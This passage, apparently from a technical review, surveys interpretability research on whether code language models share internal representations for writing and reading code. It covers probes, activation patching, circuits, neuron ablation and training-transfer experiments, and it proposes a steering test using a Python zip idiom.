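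The reversal curse is more likely to affect idioms that a model has memorised as a whole. If a model had only ever seen `zip(*[iter(s)]*3)` after requests to split data into threes, it might write the idiom on request but not recognise it elsewhere. This idiom is so puzzling that people often show the code first and then explain it, so models train on both orders. An equally opaque idiom in a rare language may have no written explanation for a model to learn from.

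## What models represent internally about code

The tests described so far judge a model by its output, so they can't show whether a model that writes the `zip` idiom has any internal representation of the shared iterator. With open models, researchers can look at the internal calculations.

### Layers and the residual stream

A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers it calculates along the way are its activations. Activations change with every input, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training.

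Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Each part calculates an update and adds it to the vector. If $h^{\ell}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, then

$$h^{\ell}=h^{\ell-1}+\text{attention}^{\ell}+\text{feed-forward}^{\ell}$$

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. As Saldaña Ulloa notes, researchers describe layers as "reading from" and "writing to" the stream, but these terms don't refer to reading and writing code.

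### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. To train one, researchers run the model on many programs, save the vectors from a chosen layer, and label each with the correct answer. They fit the probe to some of these examples and test it on the rest, without changing the model. A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations and turns the scores into probabilities:

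$$P(\text{answer}\mid h)=\text{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

Researchers could train a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the arguments of a `zip` call share one iterator. If the probe succeeded on new code, the activations would contain that information in some form. But the probe might only be detecting the word `iter`, or computing the answer itself from other information in the activations. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) includes a common check, retraining each probe on randomly shuffled labels. A probe that still scored well would be fitting noise, but passing this check doesn't rule out either of the other two explanations.

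Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, trained probes to recognise a variable's role, such as keeping a running total or the best value so far. Their results show how much surface clues can matter. For best-so-far variables, the probes scored 0.95, where chance is 0.50, but a simple classifier that saw only the characters of the preceding code scored 0.90.

Vasson and colleagues then edited programs to remove a variable's role. The probes gave the original a higher score than the edited version 81% to 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the text classifier. But the probes still labelled about 70% of the edited variables as having the role. The activations therefore responded to the variable's behaviour, though not enough for the probes to classify its role reliably.

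Even when a probe finds the right answer, the model may be unable to use it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, short Python programs that output a single digit. At each layer, they trained a probe to predict the correct digit from the model's activation. They also copied that activation into a prompt without the code and let the remaining layers produce an answer. On average, the probe first succeeded about 11 layers earlier than the second method.

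A probe choosing among ten digits will sometimes be right by luck at an early layer, which makes this delay look longer than it is. The main findings held when the probe had to be right for two or three layers in a row, but neighbouring layers are similar enough that a lucky guess can persist across them.

Adding nested function calls barely changed when the probe first succeeded. But the share of programs for which the model reached a usable answer and kept it to the end fell from 61.1% with one level of calls to 2.5% with three. The model may therefore make some wrong predictions about code because it fails to use information it has already calculated.

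### Tracking a robot while writing its program

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) tests whether a model that only learns to write programs also comes to represent what those programs do. It uses Karel, a teaching language for moving a robot around a grid. The version used has five commands (`move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`) and no loops or conditions.

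Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each on five random grids. Each training example listed the five starting grids and their final grids, followed by the program, but not the grids between commands. They trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch to predict the next token of this text. Given new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a program that produced all five final grids 92.4% of the time.

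Jin and Rinard ran each program as the model wrote it to find the robot's state after every command. They trained probes to predict three things from the model's activations: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. They used a linear probe and two small neural networks, which can learn more complicated rules. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

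During the first half of training, about 10% of the model's programs were correct. At one point it wrote nine `pickMarker` commands regardless of the grids, which made probing trivial because the robot never moved. The programs then became more varied, and the probe scores fell to their lowest point. In the last quarter of training, writing accuracy rose from 25% to over 90%, and the probe scores rose with it. Over the second half of training, the two were closely correlated ($R^2$ of 0.82 to 0.90). But the correlation comes from only about ten snapshots, and any two things that improve during training tend to correlate.

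The probes might also have calculated the robot's movements themselves, since a probe could learn to do this from activations that held only a list of the commands so far. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings, reran the same programs, and trained new probes to predict the new states from the original activations. If the activations held only a list, the probes should have learned the new meanings about as easily as the real ones.

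One set of new meanings swapped left and right. The other reassigned every command, so that `turnRight` meant "move", for example. Here is what a short program does under each, for a robot that starts facing north with no obstacles nearby:

| Command | Real meaning | Left and right swapped | Every command reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | Turns to face east | Turns to face west | Moves one space north |
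| `move` | Moves one space east | Moves one space west | Turns to face west |
| `turnRight` | Turns to face south | Turns to face south | Moves one space west |

The probes scored lower with both sets of new meanings:

| Probe | Real meaning | Left and right swapped | Every command reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Smaller network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Larger network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

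This suggests that the activations contain more than a list of commands. The larger network's score of 82.3% is weak evidence by itself because the network still scored 76.1% on meanings the model had never encountered, so the evidence comes from the difference between the scores.

When every command is reassigned, part of that difference may arise because four of the five commands turn the robot, compared with two normally, which probably makes its direction harder to track. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, and it produced a smaller drop. We would expect a smaller drop if the activations represent the robot's real state, because a probe can often get the swapped state by mirroring the real one. The drop also grew as the model got better at writing code.

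The evidence that the model plans ahead is weaker. Jin and Rinard trained probes to predict the robot's state after commands that the model hadn't written yet. Two commands ahead, the larger network scored 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for assuming that the current state wouldn't change. One command ahead, that assumption did better, with 83.9% against 79.2%. The comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage, though, because the assumption uses the exact current state, which the probe has to estimate.

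The experiment shows that a model can learn to track what its code does from text that never describes the intermediate steps. It is harder to say whether models trained on ordinary code do the same. Random programs contain no idioms to memorise, so training put more pressure on this model to track the robot than it puts on a large model to track the iterator in `zip(*[iter(s)]*3)`.

### A common space for code and English

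Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that models map different kinds of input, such as English, Chinese and code, into one shared space. Inputs with similar meanings should then have similar activations. If $a$ and $b$ mean the same thing and $u$ is unrelated, the hypothesis predicts

$$\text{sim}(h_a,h_b)>\text{sim}(h_a,h_u)$$

English sentences and their Chinese translations produced similar activations, as predicted, most clearly in the middle layers. Wu and colleagues couldn't test code in the same way. They considered pairing functions with their descriptions, but found the correspondence too loose to produce similar activations.

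The logit lens applies a model's final conversion into token scores to an earlier layer, which shows which tokens the model would favour if it skipped the remaining layers. Measured this way at 6,923 commas in Python lists, Llama 2's middle layers gave "and" a higher probability on average than the token that came next. The last layers reversed this. In function calls, the earlier layers were closer to the name of an argument, such as `end`, than to the value the program supplied.

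Wu and colleagues then changed what the model wrote. In Python, `range(n)` and `range(0, n)` both count from 0 to $n-1$, but only the second states where to start. They added the difference between the vectors for the words "start" and "end" to the activations at the opening bracket. This made Llama 2 write `range(0, n)` instead of `range(n)` in up to 67% of 159 cases. The vectors for these words can therefore influence the code the model writes, but this doesn't show that the model was using English, because `start` and `end` are also common names in code.

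Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, applied the logit lens to CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as they translated between seven programming languages (21 pairs). English words and programming keywords became much more probable about halfway through the layers, then gave way to the correct tokens near the end. When CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, for example, its middle layers favoured words such as "interval", "range" and "until", which aren't keywords in either language.

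English words were the most common, followed by programming keywords. The most prominent programming language was the one the model was writing, followed by languages such as C++ and C#. This order is partly an artifact of the method, because many keywords, such as `if` and `return`, are also English words, and C++ and C# have some of the longest keyword lists.

Programs that solved the same problem in different languages produced similar activations. But these programs came from a website that uses the same variable names, and usually the same comments, across languages, so the similarity may come partly from shared words.

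*Beyond Language* (2026) suggests that a model's representations of code have less in common with those of English than its representations of mathematics do. It replaced the model's activations for one form of a concept with those for another. Between English and mathematical notation, 65% to 73% of the model's top predictions stayed the same, compared with 16% to 22% between English and code. This doesn't rule out a common representation space, because code may simply require different next tokens.

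Better evidence for shared representations across programming languages comes from Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*. They propose that the activations $Z$ for a coding request are roughly a sum of separate parts for the function $f$, the language $\lambda$ and the strategy $s$, such as a loop or recursion:

$$Z\approx Z_0+Z_F(f)+Z_L(\lambda)+Z_S(s)$$

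If a model represents what a program does separately from the language it is written in, subtracting the activations for summing digits from those for multiplying them should leave only the difference between the two functions. Adding this difference to a request to sum digits in Rust should then make the model write a Rust program that multiplies them, even if the difference was computed from other languages. These edits worked in three recent models and generally had most of the effect of edits computed from the same language. But Christensen and colleagues had selected these models from 26 because they could still write correct code when they could no longer refer back to the request. The edits were also tested on only a few tasks, which the models could do under this restriction.

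### Neurons for particular languages

Models also have neurons, the individual units within a layer, that are active mainly on one or two languages. Kargaran and colleagues found most of these in the lowest layers, with a smaller group around layers 18 to 22 of 32. Neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the top three layers, where the model prepares its output. These were hard to isolate for Java and C#, which closely resemble several other languages.

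A neuron that is active mainly on Java may still matter little for writing Java. In December 2025, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, used the same selection method on Llama 3.1 8B and switched off its Java neurons. The model's Java score rose slightly. They therefore chose neurons with a measure that also included each neuron's effect on the model's predictions. For neuron $n$ and language $L$, it is the average over code samples $s$ of

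$$|a_n(s)|\cdot\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(s)}{\partial a_n(s)}\right|$$

Here $a_n(s)$ is the neuron's activation and $\mathcal{L}(s)$ is the model's error in predicting the tokens of the sample. A neuron scores high if it is strongly active and a small change in its activation would noticeably affect the error.

The table shows how switching off each language's neurons affected Llama 3.1 8B's writing in that language. Scores are the share of problems solved in at least one of three attempts.

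| Language | Neurons switched off | Score before | Score after | After switching off as many random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,290 | 47.6% | 6.7% | 31.1% |
| Java | 1,008 | 49.4% | 27.4% | 51.2% |
| Python | 4,656 | 46.3% | 7.9% | 37.8% |
| Go | 315 | 34.8% | 4.3% | 32.9% |
| JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.9% | 23.2% | 40.2% |

The Go neurons were quite specific to Go. Switching off 315 of them nearly eliminated correct Go programs but lowered the Python score by only about two points. The Python neurons were less specific, since switching them off also cut the JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%. Switching off a set of neurons important for all five languages, less than 1% of the total, reduced every score to zero. Switching off the same number of random neurons cut the scores by more than half, so part of the drop to zero was general damage to the model.

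Yin and colleagues didn't test whether the model could still read code in the affected language. They selected the neurons for their effect on predicting code tokens, so the loss might be limited to writing. Asking the damaged model to explain a Go program in English, or to predict the program's output, would help show whether it had lost its knowledge of Go or only its ability to write it.

### Effects of the task, language and model

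In July 2026, Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on two languages, Python and Rust. For each of 58 Python and 57 Rust concepts, Wilam wrote prompts that used the concept and others that contained only its keyword. For example, `for` might begin a loop or appear inside a string. If $A$ is the set of neurons active every time the concept appears and $B$ is the set active for the keyword alone, the share specific to the concept is

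$$\frac{|A\setminus B|}{|A|}$$

The concepts with the largest shares were broadly similar in the two models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. Wilam attributes this similarity to the task of predicting code, rather than to writing or reading it. In both models, the average share was two to three times larger in Rust than in Python.

The share of concept-specific neurons peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, whichever language the code was in. Python and Rust also shared about twice as many of these neurons in DeepSeek as in Qwen. With only two models, the study can't show which differences in design or training caused these results.

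Wilam tested the effect of switching off neurons in only one case, Python in Qwen. Removing the neurons for `import`, `try`, `while` and `assert` affected those concepts more than removing random neurons did. For `break`, removing random neurons had a larger effect. Removing fewer than about 20 neurons had no measurable effect on a concept, although probes could distinguish concepts from bare keywords with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer. The probes may have relied on simple clues, such as the quotation marks around a keyword in a string.

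### Whether writing and reading share these representations

A model that shares representations between Python and Rust could still use one to read both languages and a separate one to write them. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare reading and writing on the same programs, and none of these studies did.

| Study | Evidence on writing | Evidence on reading |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Rinard | Accuracy and probes during writing | None |
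| Chen, Guo and colleagues | None | Output prediction |
| Wu and colleagues | Steering changed the code | Activations on given code, but no questions about it |
| Kargaran and colleagues | Translation, without a separate score for writing | Translation, without a separate score for reading |
| Yin and colleagues | Accuracy with neurons switched off | Comparing and summarising programs, with no neurons switched off |
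| Wilam | None | Activations on given code, but no questions about it |
| Vasson and colleagues | Accuracy after steering | Probes for the roles of variables in given code |
| Christensen and colleagues | Accuracy after edits to activations | Activations from a program the model had read, but no questions about it |

Yin and colleagues' results suggest that a model's activations can contain more information than its answers show. They compared a model's activations on two programs to judge whether the programs did the same job. With activations from layer 9 of Llama 3.1 8B, this method scored 0.82 out of 1, while asking the model directly scored 0.68. But they tuned the cut-off for the activations on separate examples, and the model had not been trained to follow instructions. If half the pairs matched, always answering "yes" would score 0.67.

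Vasson and colleagues come closer to comparing how models read and write code. They found directions in the activations that corresponded to variables' roles in given code, then added those directions to the activations as the model wrote new code. This often changed the variables' roles but made the code less likely to be correct. Overall, the directions were not clearly better than random ones at changing roles while leaving the program working. Adding the same vector at every token is a crude intervention, so this result doesn't show that writing uses separate representations from reading.

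Another experiment by Christensen and colleagues provides the most direct link. They showed a model one program, saved its activations at a few fixed tokens after the program, and copied them into a new prompt that didn't contain the program. From these activations, Gemma 4 31B wrote a correct program in the same language in 32 of 40 cases, and none was identical to the original. When the original was in the prompt, the model copied it exactly in 39 of 40 cases. Activations from a program in one language also produced working programs in others. Two of the four algorithms were invented, so the model couldn't simply have remembered the names of those two.

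In these cases, at least, activations formed by reading a program contained enough information to write it again. But Christensen and colleagues chose algorithms that the models could reproduce well without seeing the program. Qwen3.6 27B succeeded in only 18 of 40 cases, while RWKV-7, which has a different architecture, succeeded in all 40 but copied the original exactly in 35.

They also never asked the models what the programs returned. A model might retain enough of an algorithm to write it in another language and still predict the wrong output for a particular input, as the models in *ReMind* did with programs they had written.

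## Whether producing and checking an answer use the same circuits

To find out whether a model writes and reads with the same internal components, researchers have to change those components and see which abilities suffer. The most direct comparison so far is *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025), which examines how four small models calculate sums such as 5 + 8 and how they check whether a given sum is right.

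### Activation patching

A circuit is the subset of a model's components that causally produces its behaviour on a task. These components are usually feed-forward networks and attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. The usual way to look for a circuit is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose a prompt states that Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more, gives a solution, and asks whether the solution is valid. Patching takes three runs:

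| Run | Solution in the prompt | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples | The model answers "invalid", and researchers save its activations |
| Corrupted | 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples | The model answers "valid" |
| Patched | Same as the corrupted run | Researchers replace one component's activations with those from the clean run |

The clean prompt is the one with the mistake, because "clean" means the run in which the model shows the behaviour under study, which here is catching an error.

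If the patched run moves towards "invalid", the component carries information that affects the verdict. Researchers often measure this shift by subtracting the model's score for "valid" from its score for "invalid". If the difference is 3 in the clean run, -2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the patch has recovered three of the five points, or 60%. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary.

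Testing every connection this way would take far too long, since Qwen2.5-1.5B has 84,715 of them at each token position. Edge attribution patching estimates all their effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the output is to each activation. If $z$ is an activation and $\mathcal{P}$ the difference between the two scores, the estimated effect of patching is

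$$\Delta\mathcal{P}\approx(z_{\text{clean}}-z_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{P}}{\partial z}$$

with the derivative taken in the corrupted run. The formula assumes that the output changes in a straight line as the activation changes, so it can be wrong when the two activations are far apart.

### Adding correctly but accepting a wrong sum

All four models completed every equation correctly. They also caught many errors when a solution contradicted itself, as in the clean prompt above. But they usually accepted a wrong sum if the final answer repeated it, as in "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples".

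| Model | Error in the sum only | Same error in the sum and the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

Each score is the share of pairs, one wrong solution and one right, in which the model judged both correctly. Flipping a coin for each solution would score 25%, and always answering "valid" would score zero. Three models therefore scored below chance on repeated errors. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, had a strong bias towards "valid".

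The circuits for catching errors contained less than 0.1% of each model's connections, most of them in the middle layers. They included attention heads that compare digits, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. One of these, in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, linked the digits of the final answer to the digits of the sum when they matched. It responded the same way when both numbers were correct and when both contained the same error, because they matched in either case.

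To test whether these heads control the verdict, the researchers ran the models on repeated errors but gave the heads the attention patterns from a prompt in which the numbers disagreed. The models then caught many more of the errors. Changing six heads was enough in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and changing two was enough in the Math version. The experiment shows that the heads can change the verdict, but it may exaggerate their normal influence because the researchers also multiplied the new patterns by 3.1 to 3.4.

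The circuits for calculating a sum were mostly in higher layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, probes could read the correct sum only from these layers, after the middle layers had compared the digits. Within a single forward pass, information can't travel from a higher layer back to a lower one, so the comparison can't use a sum that the model finishes calculating later.

The researchers then created the missing connection by taking Qwen2.5-1.5B's activation from layer 22, where the correct sum was readable, and adding it at layer 1. The score on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, to roughly 93%. The score on errors in the sum alone did not fall much. Similar additions helped Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B greatly, but Llama only modestly.

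This is good evidence that Qwen2.5-1.5B had calculated the right sum but did not use it to check the solution. The evidence would be stronger if activations from an unrelated sum had no such effect. The models also had to judge the solution immediately. A model that first wrote out its calculation might not need the extra connection, because the written sum would pass through the lower layers like any other text.

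The order of the layers doesn't explain all the results, though. Probes could partly read the sum from the middle layers of both Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, yet Phi-3-Mini was the best at catching repeated errors and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was the worst.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar delay, with probes for arithmetic errors staying near chance until about layer 15 and then reaching 80% to 90%. But *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), which examined 41 models that judge text, found that editing activations could change a verdict at layers before the verdict became readable. Information may therefore start to affect an answer before a probe can find it.

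The choice of task probably influenced the circuits too. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced them on solutions that contradict themselves, which a model can reject by comparing two numbers without adding, so it isn't surprising that those circuits compare digits. The study covers only pairs of single-digit numbers whose sums are between 10 and 19, and its largest model has 3.8 billion parameters. Edge attribution patching can also miss parts of a circuit.

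A model checking its own code might make the same kind of mistake, approving the program and the test because they agree, even when both are wrong.

### How far to trust a circuit

A circuit can reproduce a model's correct answers without explaining its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with one of two names. In one standard version of the test, circuits matched the model on at least 97% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong. Adding some omitted attention heads to one circuit raised the share of the model's errors it reproduced from 14% to 75%, with almost no effect on the correct answers.

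This matters for *The Validation Gap* because it identified its circuits using solutions that the models had judged correctly. The later experiments give better evidence about the models' failures because they changed activations while the models were judging repeated errors.

Circuits that look different may also do the same job. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for the task of copying a token from earlier in the text, using common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits' connections differed, but circuits found with one group of tokens generally worked on the others. Even repeated searches with the same group produced different circuits.

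Different circuits for calculating and checking therefore don't prove that a model has two separate mechanisms. In *The Validation Gap*, the circuits were also in different layers, which is somewhat better evidence. The layer-22 experiment provides even better evidence because it changed how the model used its own calculation and measured the effect.

How much two circuits overlap depends on how researchers measure it. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) studied models trained to predict steps in formal proofs. Two models' top ten attention heads overlapped a lot when a fixed rule broke ties between equally ranked heads, but much less when the ties were broken at random.

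The result can also depend on how large a circuit the search allows. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) looked for a small group of components behind code models' preference for Python over Rust, C# or PHP. They tested 15 combinations of model and language, comparing each circuit with 30 random sets of components of the same size. When the search could keep up to 12 components, only one combination produced a circuit that beat the random sets and pointed towards the right language. When it could keep up to 40, six did, including the one that had succeeded at 12.

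### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Two tasks can share most of their processing and still produce conflicting answers. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two matching sentences as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The paper traces circuits for both kinds of question in five models and finds that shared components evaluate the text, then separate components turn the evaluation into a rating or a label.

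Disabling the shared components ruined the models' judgements. In four of the five models, it damaged factual knowledge no more than disabling the same number of random components did. Transferring activations between the two kinds of question also supported the division into shared and separate components. Both kinds of question involve judging a given text, so the study doesn't show whether models also use the shared components when writing.

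A model can also represent the right answer and still give the wrong one. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether six base models and their post-trained versions could judge if statements were true, including negated ones. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly from every model, but several base models didn't use it in their answers. Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, fixed this. Laubrock patched activations between the two versions of four models to locate the change. By the middle layers, the change was in the tokens after the statement, which carry information from it to the answer.

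Similar failures occur when models read code. Using probes, Chen, Guo and colleagues often found a program's output several layers before the model could use it. For some programs, the model never became able to use it. They copied the activation from the layer where the probe first succeeded into the last few layers, which corrected 22% to 38% of these failures, depending on the type of program. The same procedure left 84% to 100% of already correct answers unchanged.

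Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did better on loops than on the same steps written out one after another. Copying the outputs of two late feed-forward networks from the loop run into the written-out run closed 83% of the gap in the score for the correct answer, but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong outputs. Copying from an unrelated program closed 30% of the gap and corrected none, so the score can change substantially without changing what the model writes.

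### Patching the same code in two tasks

In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (July 2026) came closer to comparing writing and reading on the same code. They made 45 sets of short Python functions in which a name or comment could contradict the code, for example by mentioning odd numbers when the function tests for even ones. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had to predict what each function would output and write unit tests for it. Contradictions lowered the accuracy of the predictions by an average of 40 percentage points and also made the tests less accurate.

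The researchers then patched activations between the matching and contradictory versions. In both tasks, the contradiction first affected the answer through the changed word in the early layers, then through a few other tokens in the middle layers, and finally through the last token before the answer.

The early and late stages are almost inevitable, because patching a changed word near the bottom of the network is much like changing the word itself, and patching the last token near the top is much like replacing the answer. The middle stage is more informative about how the model processes code. It was similar in the two tasks, at around layers 10 to 11 for outputs and 8 to 10 for tests, although tests also had a further stage in the part of the test already written.

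But the tasks are more similar than they sound, because the researchers measured the effect of patching on a test by having the model complete a line such as `assert compute(4) ==`, which requires it to predict an output. They also never moved activations from one task to the other, so similar layers could still hold different representations.

Christensen and colleagues moved activations from reading to writing, and models could often rebuild a program from them. They didn't test whether activations from writing can correct a misreading.

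### A proposed test for a code idiom

No published study appears to have tested whether a model uses the same representation to write and read a code idiom. A test could combine the methods above. It would need an open model and idioms that the model reliably writes correctly but often misreads. It would also need idioms that the model can read, because removing a representation can't lower a reading score that is already zero.

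Researchers would first look for activations that carry the idiom's meaning during writing. These should come from before the model writes the part that determines what the code does. Once a token is in the text, the model processes it in the same way whether the model or a user wrote it, so later activations would mix writing with reading. For the grouping idiom, two requests could lead to programs with the same beginning:

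| Request | Program | Result for `'abcdef'` |
|---|---|---|
| Split `s` into groups of three | `zip(*[iter(s)]*3)` | `abc`, `def` |
| Make a group of three copies of each letter | `zip(*[iter(s) for _ in range(3)])` | `aaa`, `bbb` and so on |

Both programs start with `zip(*[iter(s)`, but one repeats a single iterator and the other creates three. Just before `iter`, the model has the same code behind it and should write the same token next. Any difference in its activations must therefore come from the requests. Researchers might have to supply the opening characters, because models would rarely choose the longer program themselves. Averaging over many differently worded requests would give a direction for the shared iterator:

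$$d=\bar{h}_{\text{one iterator}}-\bar{h}_{\text{three iterators}}$$

The researchers would then ask what the idiom returns for a new string, and add $d$ to the activations as the model reads the code. In a separate experiment, they would remove the direction during both writing and reading. If $\hat{d}$ is $d$ scaled to a length of 1, the activation without it is

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

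For example, removing the direction $(1,0)$ from the activation $(3,4)$ leaves $(0,4)$. Running the code would give the correct answers for both tasks and avoid the shared token probabilities that undermined Saldaña Ulloa's scores for reading and writing.

Adding $d$ might improve reading merely because the direction represents the purpose of the request, "groups of three", which gives the model most of the answer. Testing a string with a leftover letter would help to detect this, because the model can't work out from the purpose alone that the code drops the letter.

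Several controls would make the results easier to interpret:

- Random directions of the same length would show how much any disturbance changes the scores. The 30 random sets used by Kumar and colleagues are a useful model.
- Directions from other idioms would show whether the effect is specific. This is a real concern, since switching off Llama 3.1 8B's C++ neurons also lowered its Java score by 36% in the study by Yin and colleagues.
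- A direction taken from reading one set of programs should work when the model reads another. If it doesn't, a failure to transfer from writing to reading means little.
- Researchers should search the layers separately in each model, because Wilam found code concepts at very different depths in Qwen and DeepSeek. They should then confirm the chosen layer on new prompts.

If the controls work, three patterns would be especially informative:

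| Adding $d$ while reading misread idioms | Removing $d$ while writing | Removing $d$ while reading idioms the model can read | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little change | Worse | Worse | One representation, with the misreadings caused by a later step |
| Little change | Worse | Little change | Two representations |
| Better | Worse | Worse | One representation that reading sometimes fails to reach |

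The claim that there are two representations would be the hardest to prove. The researchers might have chosen the wrong layer, or the model might have a backup that compensates when they remove the direction. Their evidence would be stronger if they also found a direction whose removal harmed reading but not writing.

Adding $d$ might also improve reading even if removing it has no effect on idioms the model can already read. In that case, the model could use the representation from writing when researchers supplied it, but would normally read the code in some other way.

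## Training one ability and measuring the other

Researchers can also train a model on one ability and then measure the other. If practising only reading code makes a model better at writing it, the two abilities probably share something. If its writing doesn't change, the abilities may be separate, or the training may have been too narrow to affect any other task.

This test works only if the training improves the practised ability, and even then the model may write better code for another reason. Every reading exercise contains a program, so the model also sees more code. A control model trained on the same programs without the exercises would show how much that matters. Working through programs step by step also gives the model general practice in reasoning, which should raise scores on unrelated tasks such as mathematics. Finally, a model that has learned to predict outputs can check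 its own drafts, so its final programs may improve even though its first drafts are no better.

### Training on both at once

Ding, Kaiser and colleagues (*SEMCODER*, 2024) trained a 6.7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder on examples of both writing and reading code. About 32,000 examples paired a request with a program. Another 30,000 were "forward monologues", English explanations of how a program runs on a given input. The other 31,000 were "backward monologues", which contain reasoning backward from an output to an input that could have produced it. Larger OpenAI models wrote the monologues, and the researchers kept those that reached a correct answer.

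The resulting model, SemCoder, correctly predicted 65.1% of CRUXEval's outputs, up from 41.2% for the original model, and its HumanEval score rose from 47.6% to 73.2%. But SemCoder was trained to write code as well as read it. Training on the requests and programs alone apparently gave a HumanEval score of 70.1%, so the monologues added about three points, or five of the 164 problems. Another table in the paper lists SemCoder's score as 68.3%, which would mean the monologues added nothing. This is very weak evidence that training a model to read code improved its writing.

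Most of SemCoder's improvement in reading code also depended on writing out its reasoning. When it had to answer immediately, it predicted 47.9% of the outputs correctly, compared with 43.6% for the original model.

### Better reading without better writing

*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, published in April 2026, includes a better control. The researchers ran Python programs and recorded their variables line by line. Qwen3-32B then turned the records into English explanations, and the researchers discarded any that ended with the wrong output. This left about 80 million explanations of ordinary functions and 115,000 explanations of solutions to competition problems.

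They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on a mixture that included these explanations, and trained control models on the usual mixture without them. Models of the same size had the same amount of training.

| Test | 3B, usual mixture | 3B, with explanations | 7B, usual mixture | 7B, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting outputs (CRUXEval) | 37.5% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 75.5% |
| Predicting inputs (CRUXEval) | 36.1% | 44.5% | 46.9% | 50.5% |
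| Writing (MBPP) | 52.2% | 52.4% | 63.4% | 63.2% |
| Writing (HumanEval+) | 54.3% | 53.7% | 65.2% | 65.9% |
| Writing (LiveCodeBench) | 19.5% | 20.3% | 41.4% | 41.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.8% | 72.9% | 84.2% | 82.6% |

Output prediction improved by 27 to 31 points, while every writing score changed by less than one point. This is the clearest evidence here that a model can get much better at reading code without getting better at writing it.

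This result doesn't prove that the two abilities are separate. Input prediction is also a form of reading, and it improved by only four to eight points, so the training was fairly narrow. The explanations also replaced other training examples, so they may have helped writing slightly while the loss of those examples harmed it.

The 8-billion-parameter experiment in *CWM* had a similar result. The model became much better at predicting programs' output, but its ability to fix software did not change. Meta's full 32-billion-parameter model is less informative because its training combined records of running programs, agents' work in software environments, and reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. But Meta released the model's weights from several stages of training, so other researchers can compare its abilities before and after the later stages.

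### Better drafts or better checking

*Self-Execution Simulation* then used reinforcement learning to train models, including CWM, to predict outputs and solve competition problems. For output prediction, the reward was 1 if the predicted output $\hat{y}$ matched the real output $y$ and -1 if it didn't:

$$R=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } \hat{y}=y\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

After training on both tasks, CWM correctly predicted 80.2% of its own programs' outputs on CodeContests problems, compared with 57.7% for the released version. On LiveCodeBench problems, it scored 86.5%, compared with 68.6%. These scores count each test separately, so they are more lenient than those in *ReMind*, where a program failed if any prediction was wrong.

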